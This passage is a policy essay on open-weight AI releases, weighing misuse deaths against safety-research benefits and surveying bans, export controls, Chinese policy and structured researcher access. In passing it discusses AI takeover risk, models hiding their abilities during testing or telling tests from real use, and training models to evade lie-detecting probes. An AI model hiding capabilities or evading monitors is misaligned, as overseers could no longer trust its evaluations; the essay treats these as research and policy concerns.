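100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 0.00625%

That is one part in 16,000, which would lower the expected share of people killed from 20% to 19.99875%. Greenblatt also cares about humanity losing its influence over the future, which could happen in a takeover that left many people alive. By his values, the necessary reduction is therefore even smaller.

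The table repeats the calculation for lower estimates of the danger from AI. It uses Righetti's estimate of 12,000 deaths, Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000, and the 500,000 that would result if Greenblatt's figure held for five years.

| Expected share of humanity killed by AI | Expected deaths | Cut that offsets 12,000 deaths | Cut that offsets 100,000 | Cut that offsets 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
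| 20% | 1.6 billion | 0.00075% | 0.00625% | 0.031% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.015% | 0.125% | 0.625% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 0.15% | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will develop much like earlier technologies. The essay gives no probabilities, but a reader who agreed with it might choose one of the bottom rows. In the last row, open release would have to remove an eighth of the total risk from AI to offset one year of deaths at Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 a year. His argument for release is therefore weakest for people who worry least about takeover. They can't rely on safety research to make up for those deaths, but they can still defend open weights for their economic benefits, or doubt that the models help bioterrorists much.

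Greenblatt accepts that open weights also help people outside the companies make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad on balance. Even a tiny effect in that direction would reverse the result in the top row, where a small benefit from research might otherwise outweigh the deaths from misuse. Suppose safety research on open models reduced the expected deaths by 0.02% and faster progress increased them by 0.015%. The net reduction of 0.005% would save 80,000 lives, fewer than misuse of the release would take in a year. If faster progress increased the expected deaths by 0.03%, the release would increase those deaths too, in addition to the deaths from misuse.

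Nobody can measure either effect nearly this precisely, and even the direction is uncertain. Greenblatt suggests, more speculatively, that open models could slow progress by reducing the largest companies' profits and therefore their investment. For someone who accepts his 20%, the decision depends mainly on whether open release raises or lowers the risk of takeover, and much less on whether the pandemic figure is 12,000 or 100,000.

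The comparison should also count only the research benefit that depends on the models in question. Suppose all outside safety research on open weights reduced the expected deaths by 1%, saving 16 million lives. The LessWrong analysis of 521 papers and posts suggests that most of that research could continue on small or older models. If one hundredth of the benefit depended on models capable enough to help with biological weapons, releasing them would save 160,000 lives, which would offset one year of deaths but not two. These percentages are illustrative, but they show how the benefit can be large for open weights in general and small for the most capable models.

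Greenblatt says that giving outside researchers better access to closed models would also make open weights substantially less valuable, because the benefit of a release includes only research that could not have happened without it. If a release would save 320,000 lives through research, but supervised access to closed models made three quarters of that research possible anyway, the release would save only 80,000 more lives, which is fewer than the deaths it would cause in one year. The companies could therefore weaken the case for open weights without changing their models, although supervised access would do less to show the public what AI can do.

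### Objections and replies

Some commenters thought Greenblatt's estimate of 0.1% was too low. Another thought it was too high, because terrorists could already do great damage by simpler means and rarely try to. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify a probability this low. He also worries that an early attack would inspire imitators, whereas Alexander expects early attacks to make governments act. Even if Greenblatt's estimate were ten times too low, the necessary reduction in AI deaths would be only 0.0625%, so correcting it would overturn his conclusion only if the benefit were also in doubt.

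A more serious objection is that a model might hide its abilities during testing. Its developer could then publish a model that seemed safe but could spread from computer to computer on its own, and nobody could recall it. This would increase the risk of takeover, which Greenblatt hopes open release will reduce. He concedes that developers may underestimate what a model can do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

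Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. But they note that frontier models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use. If so, the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring.

Others would start opposing releases before they do much harm, to set a precedent against more dangerous ones. Greenblatt is not persuaded, because he thinks this would mean a big political fight for a doubtful gain, over a demand that the campaigners only half believe in.

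The people who would die in a pandemic have also not consented to the trade. Greenblatt partly accepts this objection. He says it would be "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to release such a model, at least unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, made the decision. Withholding models that would help reduce the risk of takeover also endangers people without their consent, but a company could give safety researchers access to a model without giving it to terrorists.

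### When release would become harmful

Greenblatt's argument applies only up to a certain level of capability. He expects open release to be harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly. He puts that threshold at perhaps 1.5 times faster algorithmic progress, which means 18 months of improvements in the methods for building and training AI would take 12 months.

His other main threshold is autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model could copy itself to new computers, keep itself running and adjust to obstacles without human help. He is less certain about models that speed up research into new biological weapons, but thinks releasing them would probably be harmful too. He would also object to a release that revealed important training methods rival developers didn't know. But he might support releasing very capable models if researchers had basically solved the problem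 of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

Common benchmarks do not measure either of the main thresholds directly, so the best available guide is how closely open models follow closed ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Hugging Face's estimate that leading open models match closed models' scores two to five months later. On one software engineering test, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each completed 69% of the tasks, close to Claude Fable 5's score. Barry found a longer gap of six to seven months in cyber skills, which matter more for replication.

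If closed models had passed the 1.5 mark in September 2026, these lags suggest open models would pass it between November 2026 and April 2027. It might take longer, because research requires more than programming, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only about half as high as GPT-6 Astra on scientific work at the command line. The cyber gap suggests a lag of roughly half a year for replication. So open models may not have passed either threshold yet, but there would be little time to agree on a restriction after closed models did.

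Greenblatt thought large companies and governments would be somewhat unlikely to want open releases of models this capable, so he saw little need to campaign against such releases. The 2026 releases make that assumption less safe. Z.AI withheld GLM-5.3's weights until it had completed safety evaluations, then published them. Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Raschka puts only 93 days behind the closed frontier.

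### Marginal risk and total risk

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Someone who wanted help with practical biology could therefore already download a similar model, so gpt-oss-120b may have added little danger even if these models were dangerous as a group.

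This is the reasoning behind marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
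6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that only one of the seven studies they examined covered all the steps of their method adequately. When they applied the method, they found a low marginal risk from using open models to detect software vulnerabilities, but a considerable one from fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier to produce. The first result is now out of date, because by autumn 2026 attackers were using open models to search networks for weaknesses. The method can accommodate such changes, but Kapoor and colleagues say it isn't a complete guide to release decisions. It doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

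The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. A rule that allows any release adding no more than 20,000 would permit all ten if it compared each model with what was already available. Together they would cause 100,000 expected deaths a year, which is Greenblatt's figure. If the rule compared their combined effect with a world that had no such models, it would stop the third release.

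*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that AI developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use when they report marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that judging new open models only against earlier ones would be bad policy, since it could let overall risk grow exponentially. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attacks, so developers should state the added risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage.

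Open releases can also weaken the safeguards on closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that some companies' safety policies let them relax their protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. An open model could meet this condition, because anyone can remove its safeguards. The company might reason that attackers would use the open model anyway, but it may overestimate what that model can do. Some accidental harms also increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do.

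*Marginal risk is BS* adds that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If AI is expected to kill 20% of humanity, a tenth of that is still 160 million people.

Even so, marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. A developer about to publish another model as capable as Kimi K3 can reasonably consider only the risk that model would add, as long as it also counts only the added benefit. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths compares a world that has such open models with one that has none, so the developer shouldn't attribute all those deaths to one more release, or credit that release with research people could already do with Kimi K3. A government considering a ban, however, has to count the harm from every release the ban would prevent and all the research those models would have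 made possible.

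## Which researchers each kind of restriction would affect

Limits on open weights would most hurt academics and small independent groups who read or change a model's internals and have no agreement with any company. Independent evaluators who test companies' closed models and publish what they find would be less affected, because they depend on access that developers give them and do much of their work with prompts and transcripts.

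Not all safety researchers outside the AI developers depend on open weights. METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face using transcripts of OpenAI's agents, which they could have done without open weights. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their lie detectors on downloaded models, and without those they would have needed a company's permission and a lot of its help.

Developers can withdraw an evaluator's permission to test a closed model. Open models are the only capable ones that anyone can test without permission, so even evaluators who rarely look inside a model would lose some independence if developers kept every new one closed.

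### Old weights and new ones

Most of the proposed rules would leave published weights alone, so they would cost researchers almost nothing at first and more each year. Suppose releases stop on a day when the best open model is six months behind the best closed one. Two years later, closed models have advanced by another 24 months and the newest available weights are the same as before:

6 months + 24 months = 30 months behind

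The starting gap matters much less than the length of the freeze. Even if open models had been only three months behind when the freeze began, researchers who rely on them would be 27 months behind two years later. This calculation assumes that closed models keep improving, so it would not apply under the training pause that PauseAI wants. It may also overstate the gap a little, because people can keep improving old weights, as they did when they fine-tuned older models to reason at length.

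A freeze on new open-weight releases that began in December 2024, just after Meta published Llama 3.3 70B, would by now have lasted two years. Anthropic's fellows could still have developed persona vectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Bajwa and Poesio could still have compared probing with steering on Llama 3.1 8B. *AuditBench* could still have included its 56 main models, but not the versions built on Qwen 3 14B. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not have used Qwen3.5, Vetter and colleagues could not have used Gemma 3 27B, and nobody could have repeated the conditional misalignment experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1.

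Research on silent reasoning and on agents that try to get around a monitor would be harmed first, perhaps within months. Work on interpretability methods could continue for years on old models, though researchers would find it harder to tell whether the methods still applied to the models people were using.

### A ban above a capability threshold

A ban based on capability would let developers keep publishing weaker models but require them to keep stronger ones private. The United States has no such law. How much research a ban stopped would depend on its wording. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model that matches an expert virologist. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese scholar Huang Li has proposed a wider ban, covering any model that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons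 or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Many ordinary coding models can find some vulnerabilities, so a regulator who took that last condition literally could block models that a university runs on a single processor.

Regulators would also make mistakes, because they lack reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out. A cautious regulator would tend to hold back too many models, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once it is released, while a developer can still publish a harmless one after a delay. Researchers, mostly academics, would lose time waiting for those models.

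Few organisations can afford to train a model near the frontier, and governments know who they are, so these organisations are unlikely to openly defy a restriction in their own country. A leak is more plausible. Attackers would use the leaked model, but many universities would forbid their researchers from using it, so a leak could lead to much of the misuse expected from an open release while supporting little of the research.

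Companies in countries without a ban could still publish open models legally, and most of the strongest open models come from China. If the United States alone banned publication, researchers would lose future American models such as Amazon's Ergo, but both they and attackers could still download successors to the Chinese model Kimi K3. Such a ban would harm research fairly little and would probably prevent little misuse.

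### Testing before release

A testing requirement would delay the release of models that pass. Open models that fail would stay private unless their developers could make them safer. The requirement would come too late to stop the release of Kimi K3. If a foreign developer ignored the requirement and published an untested model, the government could punish domestic companies for hosting or selling it, but could not stop other people from copying it.

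A rule requiring models to pass tests before their weights are released could benefit evaluators, who would be needed to run the tests. Government institutes could gain staff and authority. Academics would benefit only if the rule gave them access to the models that failed.

American testing is formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an article about the result titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After this, developers may not feel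 free to refuse voluntary testing.

Those were closed models. Officials who wanted the same influence over an open model would have to use it before publication.

The European Union's binding AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and customers. It exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence, along with its weights and information about its design and use, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act doesn't forbid publishing such a model, but the developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure.

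The largest open models have probably passed that mark. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active weight for each fragment of text. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach the presumption after about 16 trillion fragments:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion

Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

The EU's AI Act puts few duties on researchers. It excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Researchers who fine-tune Qwen to give it a hidden goal use far less than that. European researchers are more likely to be harmed by developers avoiding the EU market than by these duties. Meta's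 licence for Llama 4, for example, grants no rights in its multimodal models to people or companies based in the EU.

### A ban on American companies using Chinese models

This ban would change only lawful use in the United States. It would not remove existing copies of Qwen and Kimi or stop Chinese companies from publishing new models. For this reason, Amodei thought in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that it would not affect the people he worries about.

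A US ban on Chinese models would affect safety researchers, many of whom use Qwen. Whether it covered a non-profit such as FAR.AI would depend on the wording. Exempting universities might not protect academics, because many of them rely on American companies to run large models for them. Two studies used Tinker, a service from the American company Thinking Machines, to retrain DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a ban, Thinking Machines would presumably have to drop the model.

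American substitutes for Chinese models are weaker. By Raschka's figures, switching from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo would set a research group back by 12 weeks. Researchers halfway through a study of Qwen would lose more time, because their results may not hold for another model. Researchers in Britain could keep using the Chinese models.

The Trump administration weighed sanctions against Chinese labs accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Financial sanctions generally bind all Americans, so they could affect universities that a rule about companies would not. Cheung and Wang note that officials in Washington have also discussed labelling models by country of origin. Labelling would not stop any research.

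### Export controls

In January 2025, the United States issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but deliberately exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the Commerce Department's explanation that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have left fewer closed models subject to control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the US government had no legal tool for controlling published weights.

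On 12 June 2026, seventeen months after issuing that rule, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model itself. The government later reversed the decision.

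A control like this would hurt evaluators more than any limit on open weights would, because it blocks access to the closed models they test. While the models were off, customers could not run even a black-box test on them. If Anthropic had found a way to readmit only Americans, the directive would still have shut out AISI's foreign staff and many students at American universities. Anyone working on downloaded weights could continue. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day, promoting it as a model any business could run on its own hardware.

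American export rules exempt published technology and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. This exemption covers a paper about a controlled model, but it doesn't let the researcher send the model itself to a foreign colleague who needs it for the experiment.

### Controls on hosting and computing power

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Hosting sites and rented processors are two obvious candidates, and controls on them could affect models that are already public.

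A government could order Hugging Face to delete a model, though copies would survive elsewhere. A researcher could check that a copy was genuine by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the one recorded for the original. But few students would know where to find a copy, and some universities would not allow them to use one.

A government that used this power would probably start with the thousands of models on Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned to remove safeguards. It would need a way to spare similar-looking research models. An automatic search for dangerous modifications might well flag the deliberately flawed models in *AuditBench*, for example.

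Controls on computing power would affect large models most, because most researchers and most criminals would have to rent the processors to run a model like Kimi K3. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, so rules for American cloud companies could cover much of the rental market. Someone determined to avoid those rules could buy hardware, rent abroad or use a stolen account. The controls would have almost no effect on models that fit on one processor, or on most white-box research.

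If cloud companies only had to check their customers' identities, most researchers would lose little. Criminals would prefer not to identify themselves, but universities can do so easily. Volunteers without an employer would have more trouble, which matters because EleutherAI began as a volunteer group.

### The effects on the four groups

Nobody has surveyed researchers on what they would lose. The estimates below are based on the access each group has now and on the assumption that the rule has no exemption for research.

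| Restriction | Company safety teams | Evaluators with access from developers | Government institutes | Academics and independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing above a threshold | Small loss: they keep their own models, but outsiders can't repeat new work on equally capable ones | Small loss: they need permission to test the newest models | Moderate loss: they must negotiate for white-box access | Largest loss, and it grows every year |
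| Testing before release | More work and some delay | Probable gain | Probable gain | Delay if models pass, loss if they fail |
| Ban on US companies using Chinese models | American teams lose Qwen, Kimi and others | American firms lose the same models | Little effect abroad | American groups may lose the services that run these models for them |
| Export controls on closed models | Foreign staff may lose access | Severe loss for foreign evaluators | Severe loss for foreign institutes | Loss of prompting experiments; work on open weights continues |
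| Controls on hosting and computing power | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Moderate loss, worst for people without an institution |

The first row is the main case in the dispute over open weights, and it would affect researchers very unevenly. If open releases stopped, Anthropic would still have Claude, while a university group studying silent reasoning could be left with an ageing copy of Kimi K3. AISI is in between, because its Model Transparency team needs weights but a government body has a better chance of negotiating for them than a professor does.

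### Whether publishing weights is free speech

A ban on publishing weights would face a legal obstacle in the United States that a rule about renting processors mostly avoids. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could argue that the First Amendment also covers weights, since researchers learn from them and sometimes publish modified weights as part of their results.

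The government could answer that nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers the way programmers read source code, and that people download weights mainly to run them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A judge could apply the same reasoning to weights that help build a weapon.

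Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and prove that the film could be banned, and a court had to be able to review the decision promptly. Similar rules for weights would help researchers, because an agency could not delay a model's release for a year by leaving the application unanswered.

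However, the First Amendment does not give researchers a right to a model that its developer keeps private, and developers have been closing models without any law requiring it.

### When developers close models themselves

Meta was for years the leading American supplier of open weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of open release. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and in April 2026 it launched its Muse Spark model without publishing the weights. It has since released Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin gives as an example of an open model small enough for a personal device. Meta also signed the July letter defending open weights, so it still supports open release in principle but is more selective about its own models.

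Some Chinese companies are selective too. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described an argument inside Alibaba in January 2026 between a technical team that wanted to release weights in full and managers who cared more about revenue. By May, *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026) warned that people could no longer assume there would be competitive open models. Kimi K3 came out two months later, so the warning was at least premature.

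Z.AI, by contrast, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but began publishing weights after DeepSeek-R1's success changed its leaders' minds. A director said that publishing weights had made the company famous, and that American customers would not have accepted a Chinese company's interface. Competition can therefore lead companies to release weights again after it has led them to stop, while a law restricting releases is less likely to be reversed.

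Legislators who ban the publication of a model can also require its developer to give researchers supervised access. Researchers have no right to such access when a company keeps a model private to earn more from it, as Alibaba does with Qwen 3 Max.

A ban on open-weight releases would affect only the models that developers would otherwise have released. If developers were going to train ten models above the ban's threshold and keep six private for business reasons, the ban would deprive researchers of only four models and prevent misuse of only those four, so estimates of either effect that count all ten are too high.

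### China's undecided position

Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, a decision in Beijing about open weights could affect researchers everywhere more than any American law. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that the government had not made such a decision. In a July speech to the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches domestic internet use closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible cause.

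China has practical reasons to keep its models open. Its companies have far less computing power than American ones, and publishing weights lets developers around the world improve their models. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to a model they can download, as Cheung and Wang explain. But in July the commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access, and The Wire China reports that the options went as far as barring public release. At a Supreme Court roundtable in May, the scholar Chen Bing had proposed three tiers. Developers would register ordinary open models, submit frontier ones to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security.

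On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposal would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Companies had to start registering certain transfers the same day, before the rules were final. The consultation closed on 15 November.

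*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) lists the thresholds for large models, as given by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A model qualifies if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, has more than 2 trillion weights, or is among the ten most capable models in the world. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is over the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is under it but could still qualify on either of the other two grounds. A model will fall out of the top ten as better ones appear, so that threshold might delay some exports without blocking them permanently.

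The draft comes close to exempting some research. Joint research that uses overseas resources could qualify for automatic licensing, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. But the controlled technologies include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, so security researchers who work with Chinese colleagues may still have to deal with the ministry.

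In his October article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a sign that China might be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights. But the state-linked account said companies could carry on as usual, and reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission for open-source release.

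So far, events fit the second reading better. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after registration began. But officials learn through registration which models companies plan to send abroad, and the government can stop granting licences automatically. If it did, researchers in every country would rely on suppliers such as Amazon, Nvidia and Mistral for new models, as Americans would under a use ban.

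Hedlin proposes that the US government prepare by paying for open models. It would promise a set sum, from a fund of tens of billions of dollars, to American developers whose models met performance and safety standards. Government agencies would favour open models when they needed to customise a model, and closed labs would sell the right to train on their models' outputs. The plan would help researchers more than defeating a ban would, because it addresses the commercial reasons for keeping weights private. It would also pay companies to publish the models that supporters of a threshold most want to keep closed, unless the safety standards excluded them.

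## Giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights

Under structured access, a developer keeps a model's weights private but lets approved researchers study the model under set conditions. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents this as a way to keep the research benefits of publication without most of the misuse. It points out that withholding a model also has risks, because outsiders who can't study it can't learn enough to help make it safe.

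Since then, people have argued mostly about how much access is enough. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) looks for the minimum access that different kinds of research need, so that developers can support the work while minimizing the spread of dangerous capabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) examines what auditors miss when they can only send a model questions. With white-box access, they can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. The paper also recommends that auditors see training methods, documentation and internal test results, and that they disclose what access they had.

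The minimum access a study needs is hard to specify in advance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes before they knew that the wording of the training instructions mattered far more than the choice of layer. They would have lost little by working with one layer, but they had to try the others to find that out.

### From application to publication

The table shows the powers a company would have at each stage of a project if a university group wanted to test a lie-detecting probe on its newest closed model. The company may never use most of them, but it has them for as long as the model runs only on its computers.

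| Stage | What the researchers do | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Describe the project, the team and the access they need | Refuse, ask for a narrower project, or not reply |
| Agreement | Accept terms on security, confidentiality and publication | Set the terms and delay the start |
| Set-up | Receive accounts and learn the system | Choose the model version, the layers and the usage limits |
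| Experiment | Send prompts, training data or code | Record everything, block requests, change the model or close the accounts |
| Publication | Write up the results and share their materials | Ask for cuts or a delay if the terms allow it, and refuse the next application |

Companies and other providers tend to explain the application process better than what happens after they grant access. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing power. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long the access would last, and at least five did not state who was responsible for how the researchers used it.

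Researchers' own universities can also delay them. Lavinda won a workspace for 25 people at a US university that required a review of even free AI tools. Lavinda asked whether supervised students could use the workspace, and 18 days later the only response was an automated ticket. This is a single case, and 18 days is not long for a university office. The same policy might have delayed someone who wanted to download Qwen.

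Groups that test models before release have even less time. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, testers can use their existing tools to find obvious problems, but they can't design a new test or repeat one that failed. If testing takes longer, though, the company may keep changing the model and release something different from what the testers examined.

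Even if the company never censors a paper, a group that needs its approval for the next application has a reason to describe bad results gently. Hollinsworth and colleagues could report false answers from well-known open models without wondering whether the developers would give them access again.

### What each kind of access allows and what it could leak

The developer of a closed model can give outside researchers more than chat access in several ways. These differ in which experiments they allow and in what an outsider could learn or steal.

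| Option | Experiments it permits | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for the next fragment of text | More precise measurement of what a model tends to do | Details of the model's design, such as its width |
| Activations | Probes, and steering if users can change the activations too | More of the design, and data that would help someone copy the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Planting hidden goals, and testing whether safeguards survive training | Methods for removing safeguards |
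| Remote execution of researchers' code | Most experiments with probes and steering | Whatever the code sends back |
| Secure room or hardware enclave | Potentially all white-box work | What visitors remember or smuggle out, or what a flaw in the enclave exposes |
| Custody by a public institute | Whatever the institute allows | The weights themselves, if someone breaks into the institute |

Even probabilities reveal something about a model's design. Imagine a model whose last layer produces two numbers, *a* and *b*, and which chooses among four fragments of text. It gives them the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. One prompt produces (1, 0), so the scores are (1, 0, 1, 1). Another produces (0, 1), so they are (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt gives the scores (2, 3, 5, −1), which equal twice the first list plus three times the second:

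2 × (1, 0, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, −1)

If every later list of scores is a mixture of the first two, an outsider can tell that the model's last layer produces two numbers. For a model as wide as Kimi K3, the outsider would need slightly more than 7,168 lists to find the width. A competitor could use the width to estimate the model's size. The company can make this harder by rounding the scores or returning only the highest few, but researchers then get less precise data.

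A fine-tuning service can help attackers more directly, because they can use it to weaken a closed model's refusals. But Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can detect such an attempt and cut the user off.

Most fine-tuning services also let users choose the training examples but not the formula that scores the model's mistakes. Researchers need to change that formula for some of the most useful tests of a lie detector. For example, they might reward a model for lying while keeping its probe score low, to see whether it can learn to evade the probe. Charnock and colleagues classify the ability to change the formula as white-box access, and ordinary fine-tuning on custom data as "grey-box" access, which falls between black-box and white-box.

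Remote execution, in which researchers send their code to the computer that runs the model, can greatly reduce how much data leaves the company. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts. Saving one activation for each transcript, from one layer of a model as wide as Kimi K3, would produce over a billion numbers:

163,016 × 7,168 ≈ 1.17 billion

If the code instead applied the probe on the company's server and returned only a score for each transcript, just 163,016 numbers would leave the server. But allowing only scores out would rule out other work. For example, researchers train sparse autoencoders on very large numbers of activations, so they would have to do all of that training on the company's machines.

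In a secure room, researchers use the company's equipment on its premises. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries already use, including escorts, staff screening and temporary accounts that expire automatically. A secure room could work well for a two-week audit, but it would be much less practical for a doctoral student who needs to keep coming back over three years to test new ideas.

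A hardware enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its contents so that even the machine's owner can't read them. A company could load its secret weights into the enclave and an evaluator could load a secret test, and each would see only the result. This also protects the evaluator, because the company could not train its next model on the test questions. For now, all parties have to be online at the same time, and Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them for large-scale computations.

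RUSI, a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce of companies, evaluators and security experts to study these risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), recommends that security concerns not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

Under public custody, a government institute would hold a copy of the weights and decide who could work on them. The developer could no longer end a study by retiring the model or closing a researcher's account. The institute would become another target for thieves, and it would need expensive hardware. It could start with retired models, which are usually less dangerous than current ones and worth less to competitors. An institute that held GPT-4o, for instance, could let researchers repeat the original emergent misalignment experiment after OpenAI shuts the model down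 in January 2027.

Companies would probably not hand over current weights unless a law required it. Toh and Jain make a related proposal that national AI safety institutes or other regulators, rather than developers, set the rules on who may use the most capable models. That would prevent a company from excluding its critics, although a regulator could exclude people too.

### A probe experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric

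Researchers can already use remote execution on open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run by Northeastern University with a supercomputing centre in Illinois, lets them read and change the internals of models it hosts. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and researchers use it for free.

A researcher with only a laptop could use NDIF to build the simple lie detector that subtracts average activations on honest answers from average activations on deceptive ones. NDIF offers Llama 3.1 405B, for example, which takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Without NDIF, the researcher would need eleven 80-gigabyte processors just to load the model.

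The researcher writes the code with NNsight, the software behind NDIF, and tries it on a small model first. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains that NNsight records steps such as "take the output of layer 60, then average it over these answers" as a graph instead of running them straight away. When the researcher changes one setting, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the large model in memory. NDIF carries out the steps at the right points while the model processes the answers, then returns only the values the researcher marked for saving.

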